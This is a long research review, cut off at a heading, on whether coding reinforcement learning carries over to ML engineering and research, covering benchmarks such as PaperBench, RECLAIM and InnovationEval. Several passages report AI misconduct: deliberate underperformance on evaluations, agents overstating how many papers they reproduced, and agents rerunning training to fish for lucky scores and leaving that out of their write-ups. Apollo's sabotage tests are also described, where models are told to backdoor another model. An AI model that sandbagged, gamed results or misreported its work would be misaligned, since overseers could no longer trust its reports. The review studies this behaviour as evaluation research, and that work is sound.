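Comparing models within the same family removes some of the differences between companies. OpenAI has released coding-specialized Codex models alongside general models of the same generation. If a Codex model and its general counterpart shared a starting point and differed only in coding RL, the gap between their ML scores would directly measure how much coding RL improves machine learning engineering.

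The coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seems to be better than GPT-5.1 at both coding and machine learning engineering. It scored higher on SWE-Lancer, on replicating code changes by OpenAI's staff (53% compared with 45%), on the 30 Kaggle contests and on replicating papers. It gained 5 points on the Kaggle contests and 13 on SWE-Lancer, or 0.41 and 0.68 in log-odds. However, 5 points on 30 contests is only one and a half medals, and OpenAI must have averaged several attempts, because a score such as 12% is not a whole number of contests.

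The two models differed in more than their training on coding. OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on an updated reasoning model that it had trained on tasks in software engineering, mathematics, research, medicine and computer use. It hasn't disclosed whether the research tasks included ML engineering. If they did, that could also explain the higher medal rate. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was also the first model OpenAI trained in compaction, which lets a model continue a task after filling its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. That should help in a 24-hour contest, where long training logs take up space. A model that keeps working for longer can win more medals without making better modeling decisions.

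GPT-5.1-Codex, an earlier coding model from the same generation, makes specialization look less important. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5.1-Codex-Max coding model* reports that it scored 66.3% on SWE-Lancer, about the same as the 67% in the review, which is probably GPT-5.1's score. If so, specializing in coding gave GPT-5.1-Codex no advantage on this test, and the improvement came from whatever OpenAI changed between its two coding models. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77.9% and GPT-5.1-Codex scored 73.7%.

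For the next generation, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2-Codex and the general model GPT-5.2 Thinking scored the same at replicating its staff's code changes. Because neither model coded better on this measure, comparing them doesn't show whether such a gain would transfer. GPT-5.2-Codex did worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the 30 Kaggle contests but better than GPT-5, which would put its medal rate between 8% and 17%. However, it set a new high for OpenAI's models at replicating papers. The extra training may have helped with implementing a written method but not with tuning a model to beat other contestants, or the medal rate may have fallen by chance.

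Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, also compared these models. Its sabotage tests are short ML engineering tasks that instruct a model to compromise another model by fine-tuning it, for example by adding a backdoor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* reports Apollo's scores, out of 1, as 0.75 for the general model GPT-5.2, 0.66 for its coding sibling GPT-5.2-Codex, and 0.88 for the next coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. These differences may not be purely differences in skill, because a model's score may also depend on how willingly it follows an instruction to do damage.

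GPT-5.3-Codex is less suited to this comparison, because OpenAI presents it as a combination of GPT-5.2-Codex's coding and GPT-5.2's reasoning and professional knowledge. It scored 13 points higher than GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but OpenAI found it close to both earlier models on Monorepo-Bench and slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex at diagnosing real problems from OpenAI's own research. So a large gain on a public coding benchmark came with no gain on internal software tasks, even though those tasks are closer to the benchmark than ML engineering is.

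The stall may have other causes. Apollo saw GPT-5.3-Codex deliberately underperform on some biology and chemistry questions. If it did the same on the research tests, its scores would understate its ability. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* argues that OpenAI has good commercial reasons to raise its coding scores, but less reason to spend time finding the best harness for its self-improvement tests, where high scores would bring extra safety obligations.

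OpenAI left MLE-bench out of its tests for GPT-5.3-Codex, but used it again for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5. As a result, there is no medal rate from OpenAI for the Codex model with the largest jump on Terminal-Bench in the table.

### One general factor

Coding and ML scores might rise together because both depend on a broader ability. Psychologists explain correlations between people's scores on different mental tests this way, and call what the scores have in common the general factor, or g. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies the idea to AI, with 39 models in place of the people and 14 benchmarks in place of the tests.

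In the simplest version, a model's score on a benchmark, after rescaling to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, is

zᵢⱼ = aⱼ gᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here gᵢ is the general ability of model i, aⱼ is how strongly benchmark j depends on it, and eᵢⱼ is the remainder of the score. If the remainders on two benchmarks are unrelated, the correlation between their scores is the product of their a values. Two benchmarks with a = 0.85 would have a correlation of 0.72 even if neither skill affected the other.

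Correlations between real benchmarks are about that high. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models and finds a median correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. If the general factor alone produces the 0.68, the correlation left between two benchmarks in the same category after removing that factor is roughly (0.79 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.34. A model that is unusually good at one kind of coding for its general level is therefore somewhat likely to be unusually good at another. It is an open question whether ML engineering is close enough to coding to share this extra correlation.

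Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a different method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum, called the first component, accounted for about half the variation. All its listed weights are positive and fairly similar, including 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.26 for WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning problems. Neither MLE-bench nor RE-Bench is among the benchmarks with large weights. Epoch AI estimated missing scores from the data it had, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

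The second component was much weaker and only borderline significant. It gives positive weights to tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as office work and operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because Claude models scored highest on it. Three Claude models also lead the RE-Bench table, but Claudiness matches the ranking less well further down. Claude Opus 4 has one of the highest Claudiness scores in the analysis and GPT-5 has the lowest, but GPT-5 passed 38% of its RE-Bench attempts, compared with 19% for Claude Opus 4.

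Other analysts disagree about how many factors there are. *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found a single factor and another that found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. It attributes the disagreement partly to the choice of tests, since an analysis can't find an ability that none of its benchmarks measure. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces Epoch AI's single scale with four axes, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models.

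### What time does to a correlation

Scores can correlate highly across several years of releases without any transfer, because almost everything about the models improves over time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that benchmarks covering long periods will correlate more strongly for this reason.

Suppose scores on a coding benchmark and an ML benchmark both rise by 20 points a year for unrelated reasons, and individual models scatter around each trend independently, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If developers release models evenly over three years, the trend spreads the scores over 60 points, which gives a variance of 60² / 12 = 300, and the scatter adds 5² = 25. The correlation is then 300 / 325, or 0.92. Among models released in the same three months, the trend covers only 5 points and has a variance of about 2.1, so the correlation falls to 2.1 / 27.1,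 or 0.08.

Comparing changes from one release to the next, as in the table of pairs, removes much of the trend shared by coding and ML engineering scores. But the changes still share a cause, because the same company decides, over the same few months, how much pretraining, coding RL and ML practice to put into its next model.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to develop each one. Coding RL would improve ML engineering in the deep world if it raised the underlying ability, but in the contingent world a developer would have to train for ML engineering separately. The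 truth is probably somewhere in between. Epoch AI takes the existence of Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

One test would be whether models improve at an unusual skill that no developer has trained for as they improve at everything else. Epoch AI points out that outsiders can't be sure which skills are unusual, because they don't know what the training data contains. ML engineering would be an especially poor choice, since AI developers have an obvious reason to train models on it.

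## Implementing experiments and replicating papers

Like software repair, replicating a paper requires an agent to turn a written request into working code, but the agent gets no tests to confirm that the code is right. Coding RL therefore gives a model constant practice at some of the skills replication needs and little practice at others.

### How PaperBench grades a replication

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) tests agents on replicating 20 papers from ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. For each paper, the agent gets the text and clarifications from the paper's authors. It may browse the web but may not look at the authors' code or anyone else's replication. It has to write a codebase from scratch, including one script that runs all the experiments.

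When the agent finishes, the graders copy the codebase to a fresh machine with a GPU and run the script. This lets them distinguish results the code produces from numbers the agent typed into a file. A language model then grades the work against a rubric that the agent never sees. OpenAI's engineers wrote the rubric over several weeks with one of the paper's authors.

A rubric is a tree. Its main branches are the parts of the paper that matter most, and these divide into smaller and smaller requirements until each one is a simple pass/fail check. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 checks of three kinds:

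- Code (3,674 checks): the source code appears to implement something correctly.
- Execution (4,076 checks): the script ran that part of the experiment.
- Results (566 checks): the output agrees with the paper.

Each item is weighted by importance, and a branch's score is the weighted average of the items directly below it. Suppose an agent tries to replicate *DeepSeekMath* and is graded on an invented rubric with just two branches and six checks.

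| Branch | Check | Kind | Weight | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method (weight 2) | The code computes advantages correctly | Code | 2 | Yes |
| | The code makes 64 attempts per question | Code | 1 | Yes |
| | The code penalizes drift from the reference model | Code | 1 | No |
| Gain on school word problems (weight 3) | The code can train and test the model | Code | 1 | Yes |
| | The script trains the model and records its scores | Execution | 1 | Yes |
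| | Accuracy rises by about five points | Results | 2 | No |

The first branch scores 3/4, or 0.75, and the second scores 2/4, or 0.5. The whole replication scores (2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.5) / 5 = 60%, although it didn't reproduce the paper's result. If the training had crashed at the start, the second branch would have scored 0.25 and the total would have been 45%. An agent can therefore earn a respectable score without completing any experiments.

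### Early scores and the human baseline

In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the standard harness, at 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and four other models scored under 10%. Most models stopped early, reporting that they had finished or had hit a problem they couldn't solve. Starace and colleagues then removed the option to stop and prompted the models to work one step at a time. o1's score rose to 24.4%, but Claude's fell to 16.1%, so the ranking of the two models depended on the harness.

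For comparison, eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one attempted four of the papers. Three people tried each paper, and the one who did best kept working for longer. On the three papers that people worked on for the full 48 hours, the best human attempts averaged 41.4%, and o1 averaged 26.6%. For the first few hours o1 was ahead, because it wrote a lot of code while the people were still reading, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day.

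Starace and colleagues also scored each kind of check separately. The table gives the percentage of the available marks.

| | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, standard harness | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| o1, standard harness | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| o1, unable to stop early | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| o1, unable to stop early, 36 hours | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Best human attempts (three papers) | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

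Making o1 keep working more than doubled its code score but didn't raise its execution score. The extra code evidently didn't lead to more finished experiments. The agents' scripts were allowed 12 hours on the fresh machine but ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, which is very little time to repeat a whole paper's experiments.

The human attempts also scored much lower on matching the results than on writing the code, so part of the drop comes from the difficulty of the task and the limited time. But the drop was steeper for o1. Its execution score was about a tenth of its code score, or about a sixth when it had 36 hours, while the human execution score was more than a quarter of the human code score.

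The code marks are also the least reliable. Starace and colleagues measured their grader's agreement with human experts using F1, where 1 is perfect agreement. The grader scored 0.94 on results and 0.72 on code. The lower score on code is unsurprising, since it is hard to tell whether code is correct without running it.

### Later scores

Grading only the code is much cheaper, so OpenAI also released PaperBench Code-Dev, a version that doesn't run anything. o1 scored 43.4% on it, but its code score on a paper only weakly predicted its full score (correlation 0.48). *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) cuts the test down further by using a small set of papers from Code-Dev and stopping each agent after an hour.

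By early 2026, reported scores were much higher. Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K2.5* gives these figures:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73.1% | 47.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 72.9% |

The row is labeled only "PaperBench" and may refer to the code-only version, so it would be wrong to say that scores rose from 21% to 73%. Within the table, the models rank in the same order on software repair and on replication, which any of the shared causes described earlier could explain. But the gaps between models differ in size. GPT-5.2 is 3.2 points ahead of Kimi K2.5 on repair and level with it on replication, while Claude Opus 4.5 is less than a point ahead of GPT-5.2 on repair and 9 points ahead on replication.

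OpenAI measured GPT-5.2-Codex's record score on yet another version of the benchmark, with ten papers that need little outside data and no web browsing allowed.

### With and without the authors' code

PaperBench withholds the authors' code. Other benchmarks supply some of it, which helps to show how much of the difficulty lies in writing code. In CORE-Bench, the agent has to rerun a repository that is known to work, and recent models score near the maximum. AutoExperiment removes up to five functions from working repositories and asks the agent to fill them in. EXP-Bench provides a research question, an outline of the method and some starter code, and the agent designs and runs the experiment.

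*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorts 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 by what their authors released, which determines how much the agent has to build. For 34 papers, the authors released code, data and trained models. For 33, they released no trained model, so the agent has to train one. For the other 33, they released no code.

For each paper, the researchers chose the experiment that supports its main claim with the least compute and recorded the number to reproduce. One paper, for example, presents a way of adapting an image model without the usual training calculations, and the agent has to reach 79.42% accuracy on a standard set of images. The agent gets the target number and up to 96 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU, but not the exact settings behind the number. A language model then traces each reported number back to the run that produced it. Three people also graded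 the runs without seeing the model's scores, and their verdicts on which papers the agents had reproduced agreed with the model's at an F1 of 0.82.

The best of four agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of the papers with everything released, 27% of those without a trained model and 12% of those without code. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did slightly better on the papers without code, at 15%. As a rough human comparison, Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code. The papers and standards differed, so the size of the gap means little.

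The fall from 41% to 12% suggests that having to write the code makes replication much harder. But the two groups contain different papers, and authors who release nothing may also write vaguer descriptions. The agents may have seen the released code during pretraining, which would raise the 41%. Even when given the code, data and model, the best agent failed on most papers, so writing code can't be the only obstacle.

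As in PaperBench, the agents often reproduced part of a paper but not all of it. On papers without a trained model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got at least a partial result for 22 of 33 but fully reproduced only 9. The weakest agent, MiniMax-M2.7, got at least a partial result for 9. Full reproduction rates varied less between agents, from 15% to 27%. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost and ran each agent once per paper, so the results probably understate what the best models can do.

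### Two unpublished research questions

In a replication, the paper's authors have already chosen the question and the method. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when the agent has to make those choices as well. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers, had it write its own paper on each, and asked researchers who had written the originals to review the results as they would conference submissions. The agent couldn't look up the answers because the originals weren't public, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

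One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect a change in the kind of data given to a model that makes predictions from tables. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source harness called OpenClaw, had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, a separate GPU budget and full web access.

The agent did all the engineering without human help. It reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the agent found and fixed the fault. The researchers stepped in only to repair a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. This was better than most collaborators expected, as 9 of 11 had predicted before the experiment that the agent would get stuck in errors it couldn't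 resolve.

The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got 2 and the data paper got 1. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand" and thought the traits it studied looked hand-picked. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the data paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. Both reviewers found the writing very hard to follow.

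The logs show that the agent started with good ideas, which both reviewers said resembled their own early approaches. But it tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the tests failed. In the personas project, it had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. In the data project, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time building a case that the problem had no solution.

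The agent could send drafts to AI reviewers, and its own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. These reviews raised many of the points that the human reviewers later made, including the hand-picked traits and the general conclusion drawn from a few failed signals. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, but never went back to look for a better approach. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the AI reviews might not be a reliable guide to quality, since a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right both times.

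To check whether the harness had caused the poor results, they repeated the data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex harness. This agent improved on the earlier run by finding a real dataset, but its experiments were again too small and it ended with a negative result.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The instructions also required a paper, which may have pushed the agent towards writing up a failure. But the most serious objections concerned the choice of data and the logic of the conclusions, which are unlikely to be matters of taste. The contrast with ordinary software is also large. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a similar setup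 with an older Claude model built and released an iPhone app.

### Skills that look carried over from coding

None of these studies tested a model before and after coding RL, so they can show which skills are strong in models trained heavily on coding, but not whether the training caused those strengths.

Coding RL probably helps most with writing and debugging code, because it gives models direct practice at this kind of work. The Kirgis experiment is the clearest evidence, and Salunkhe and colleagues found something similar with weaker models. Only 24 of the 400 attempts in their study failed mainly because the agent couldn't install or build the software, and MiniMax-M2.7 accounted for 11 of those. When a package didn't support the cluster's processors, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rebuilt it from source. It also rewrote a scoring program that had run out of memory and checked the new version against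 the original.

Agents also seem fairly good at reading a specification, at least at first. They earned most of their PaperBench marks by turning a paper's text into plausible code. The coding experiment by Mehta and colleagues adds some causal evidence, though only on software tasks. Their model became more thorough at implementing every listed requirement. But in 46 of the 400 *RECLAIM* attempts, the agent ran the wrong experiment. Over several days, agents also lose track of instructions they have already acknowledged. Both papers in the Kirgis experiment exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review.

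The evidence on persistence is mixed. Agents keep working when something is visibly broken, but often stop once the code runs, even if the result is poor. They also stop early in ordinary programming. Salunkhe and colleagues cite MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild whole programs, where 97.4% of attempts ended before the agent had used half its token budget. The agents tended to submit as soon as they passed the visible tests. As discussed earlier, coding RL might teach this habit. It is plausible but unconfirmed that the same training could produce both persistence at debugging and a readiness to stop early.

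### Skills that lag

The clearest weakness is budgeting compute. Failed attempts in *RECLAIM* used an average of 29% of their GPU budget. On the 12 most expensive papers, the four agents used 6.2% of their budget and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. Some of this budget went unspent because of other failures, since an agent without working code has nothing to run. But the agents in the Kirgis experiment had working code and could check their spending at any time, and they still left more than half of their model budget unused. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer.

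GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper, with nearly 100 hours remaining. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models are poor at estimating how much they can do in an hour because they learn from text about people, who work much more slowly. Software repair probably offers little practice at this, since running the tests takes little compute and an agent seldom has to choose between one large experiment and ten small ones.

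Agents also struggle with choices that a paper leaves open. Their low success rate on papers without code is consistent with this, and the choice of data was one of the main complaints in the Kirgis reviews. PaperBench tests the ability to make such choices less, because its clarifications fill some of the gaps. Results for Faraday, the replication model that Falck and colleagues trained, suggest that direct practice can improve these choices.

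It is harder to say whether agents notice silent bugs, such as the shuffled labels described earlier, because none of these benchmarks plants bugs and counts how often agents find them. The indirect evidence is discouraging. The most common mistake in *RECLAIM* was to write the method and never check any part of it against the paper's numbers, which happened in 63 of 400 attempts. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method usually made such a check before using much compute. In another 76 attempts, the agent followed the right procedure but missed the target number. Silent bugs may explain some of these misses and bad luck others, but Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell which because nobody repeated the experiments by hand on the same machines.

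The agents' reports of their own success were also inaccurate. MiniMax-M2.7 reported reproducing 43 papers, but the grader confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, claiming 19 when the grader confirmed 27.

OpenAI tests diagnosis more directly with 20 problems from its own research, such as strange training metrics and unexplained drops in performance. Each had delayed a major project by at least a day. GPT-5.2-Codex did no better on these than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although it was better at replicating papers. This suggests that a model can improve at building experiments without getting better at working out what went wrong in them, but 20 problems are too few to rule out a modest gain in diagnosis.

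In one encouraging case, from the data project, repeating the experiment on a second model briefly seemed to reverse the agent's conclusion. The surprising result gave the agent a reason to check the statistics, and it found an error. A bug that produces the expected answer would not give it that reason.

The evidence is thinnest on fair baselines. A baseline is an existing method that a researcher compares with a new one. The comparison is misleading if the new method gets more tuning or compute. PaperBench and *RECLAIM* barely test this skill, because the original authors have already chosen the comparisons. The Kirgis experiment includes one fair comparison and one questionable one. In the personas project, after an AI reviewer demanded stronger experiments, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own. Its main claim no longer held, and it reported this honestly.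 In the data project, the agent wrote its own versions of competing methods instead of using the released code, which its AI reviewer counted as a weakness. The agent could evidently run a fair comparison when prompted, but two projects are too few to show how often it would do so unprompted.

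## Inventing methods and judging without quick feedback

No program can readily check whether a comparison is fair. The same is true of choosing which idea to pursue, deciding what an ambiguous result means, and knowing when to give up. There is an argument that models will improve more slowly at this part of research than at coding because of the way developers train them:

1. RLVR improves a skill only where a quick and reliable check can tell good attempts from bad ones.
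2. Choosing a research direction or reading an ambiguous result has no such check.
3. What a model learns on checkable tasks carries over to other work only in part.
4. So models will get better at choosing and judging more slowly than at coding, and may level off at a lower standard.

The philosopher Toby Ord made a version of this argument in June 2026, in response to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes how much of its AI development the company has handed to its models. Ord disputes Anthropic's claim that every capability it can measure has improved along the same curve.

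### How well the argument holds up

There is usually no quick way to check a choice of direction. Suppose an engineer has enough GPUs for one large training run and must choose between two ways of cleaning the data. The result arrives weeks later, depends on dozens of other choices, and doesn't show what the rejected method would have achieved. If a developer rewarded a model for the final result, careless choices in a successful project would get the same advantage as good ones, and a sound choice that turned out badly by chance would count as a mistake. The group-relative method would also need several attempts at the whole project to calculate a single set of advantages.

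The evidence on partial transfer is more mixed. In the experiments described earlier, RL on code sometimes improved and sometimes damaged performance on questions outside code. A similar gap exists within software. METR reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would not accept about half of the test-passing SWE-bench fixes written by recent agents. Coding RL rewards a model for passing tests like these, which evidently don't cover everything maintainers require.

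If only part of a gain in coding transferred to research judgment, judgment would lag behind coding but keep improving. A hypothetical model might get its code right 50% of the time and its research judgment right 20% of the time, with 30% of any coding gain, measured in log-odds, carrying over to judgment. Training that raises coding from 50% to 95% is a gain of 2.94, so judgment gains 0.88 and rises to 38%. Another coding gain of the same size raises coding to 99.7% and judgment to 59%.

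Judgment would level off only if something else also happened. For example, the share that carries over might shrink if coding mainly teaches general habits, such as checking one's work, that the model eventually masters. Or coding tasks might become so easy that every attempt passes and the model stops learning from them. Both are plausible, but they are extra assumptions, so the prediction of a lag is better supported than the prediction of a ceiling.

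### Anthropic's position

Anthropic partly accepts this argument. It reports that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals, in both engineering and research. It also thinks people still have better research taste, which includes knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. It says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could produce that kind of judgment, and in one of its three scenarios for the future, they don't and progress stalls.

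Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, however, because every capability it can measure "has so far followed the same curve", including code quality and success on open-ended tasks. But skills that are easy to check are easier both to measure and to train, so unmeasured skills could be improving more slowly. The disagreement is over whether progress on measured skills predicts progress on unmeasured ones.

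One of Anthropic's replies is that research seldom depends on inspired choices. Breakthroughs such as the transformer, the architecture of current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Much of this work has a result that can be measured as a number. For example, Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

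This task suits RLVR almost perfectly, since the goal is fixed and timing a program gives quick feedback. Another Anthropic experiment left more to the agents, which had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

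Other researchers are turning method invention into tasks with a grader. *MLS-Bench* has 140 tasks, across 12 areas of machine learning, in which an agent must improve one component of a system and show that the improvement holds in other settings and at larger scale. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate such tasks automatically in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, partly because existing collections suffer from contamination and poor evaluation methods. Developers could use these tasks to train agents as well as test them. *Beyond hill climbing*, from the investor's publication Air Street Press, describes early signs that practice on more varied tasks improves results on unseen problems.

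Anthropic also argues that the missing judgment may matter less than it seems. If setting direction is a small share of the work and models do the rest, each person can steer much more work. Suppose direction-setting is 5% of the work and models do the other 95% ten times as fast. The whole job then takes 14.5% as long, which makes it about seven times as fast. Even if the models' share took no time, the job could go only 20 times as fast. This calculation assumes that the amount of human work stays the same, which is doubtful because faster experiments produce more results to interpret. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

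### Is judgment improving?

The other reply is that models are also improving at skills that can't be readily checked. Anthropic's main evidence comes from sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

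Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The standard error of that difference is about 6 points, assuming the two results are independent, so the improvement is probably real.

The absolute figures are much less impressive, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher was about to go wrong. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If every step belonged to one of these two groups, a model with scores of 64% and 20% would beat the researcher overall only if the researcher was about to go wrong at more than two-thirds of the steps. Anthropic uses the test mainly to compare models over time and doesn't present it as a fair contest between models and people.

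Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic also rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, again as judged by a Claude model. In one example, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. Any research engineer would find this useful. But although nobody knew at the start what the answer looked like, Claude could check a fix by seeing whether the jobs still crashed. Progress on tasks like this isn't good evidence about decisions that nobody can check for months.

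Code quality may be a better example. Many, but not all, Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Tests can't show whether another engineer will find code easy to build on. If those opinions are right, a skill that depends partly on taste improved quickly while developers were training models heavily on code. But this skill is very close to what the models were trained on.

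### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a new method and show that it works, as a successful machine learning researcher does. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe the first results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Their task was to invent a technique for post-training (the training that follows text prediction) that would beat a strong existing baseline.

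The yardstick was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper. Owen and Bye measured success as the share of SDPO's improvement that an agent achieved:

share = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

As a hypothetical example, if the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a method that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain.

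On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35%. But its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only improvements within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. The method also seems to have come from earlier work that the model had already learned. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

The agents' write-ups made their work look much better than it was. When they couldn't make progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean, even though nothing has improved. Both agents noted in their transcripts that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions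 of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all.

Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work the methods drew on. Owen and Bye think the reruns were probably reward hacking, though they are unsure how far the models intended to cheat. Either way, a person would have to check everything carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the research.

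Coding RL might encourage this behavior. When a model rewrites a program ten times until it passes a thorough set of tests, it can leave out the nine failed versions because the tests have almost no noise and the final program works. The same habit could do harm in research, since reporting only the best of ten runs of a noisy experiment gives a false result. This is a guess about the cause, because InnovationEval doesn't compare models before and after coding RL.

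### When the models knew the answer

Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, came out while Epoch AI was finishing the work. These models no longer had to invent anything, but they still didn't fully solve the task.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its account of the work never mentioned the method, although it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Owen and Bye think memory accounts for most of its score. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several negative experiments. It then presented a different change as its main contribution, although that change added little to the score.

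In a separate test, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. This should have helped even more than remembering some of the details, but Fable 5 still fell short of the published result. They conclude that coming up with ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

This complicates the argument that judgment will lag. If coding practice had taught models everything they needed to carry out an idea, giving them the idea should have been enough. It also counts against Anthropic's reply that much research ends in a measurable number, because InnovationEval had such a number and the agents still did poorly. Unlike a program's running time, though, that number took substantial resources to measure and varied from run to run.

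The comparison with SDPO is harsh. People publish the methods that worked, so SDPO is a success selected from what were probably many human attempts at similar problems. Most competent researchers given 3,000 GPU-hours might not find anything as good either. A fairer test would give several of them the same budget and count how many found a method as good as SDPO. InnovationEval has also used only one human method so far, and how well agents seem to invent methods evidently depends a lot on the problem. Anthropic's agents did far better on the supervision problem, where the two human researchers had left much more room for improvement. Owen and Bye also stress that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

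A developer could, in principle, train on tasks like this one. In the Kimi experiment described earlier, each training step used 128 attempts. At 3,000 GPU-hours per attempt, one step would take 384,000 GPU-hours. All 108 steps would take about 41 million, or almost six months on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. That is very expensive for so little training, but a large developer could find the hardware. Smaller experiments would use less compute, but they could reward methods that stop working at full size, as happened with the supervision result. So the lack of a quick check is partly a matter of expense, at least when someone has already decided what to improve and how to score it.

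### FrontierML

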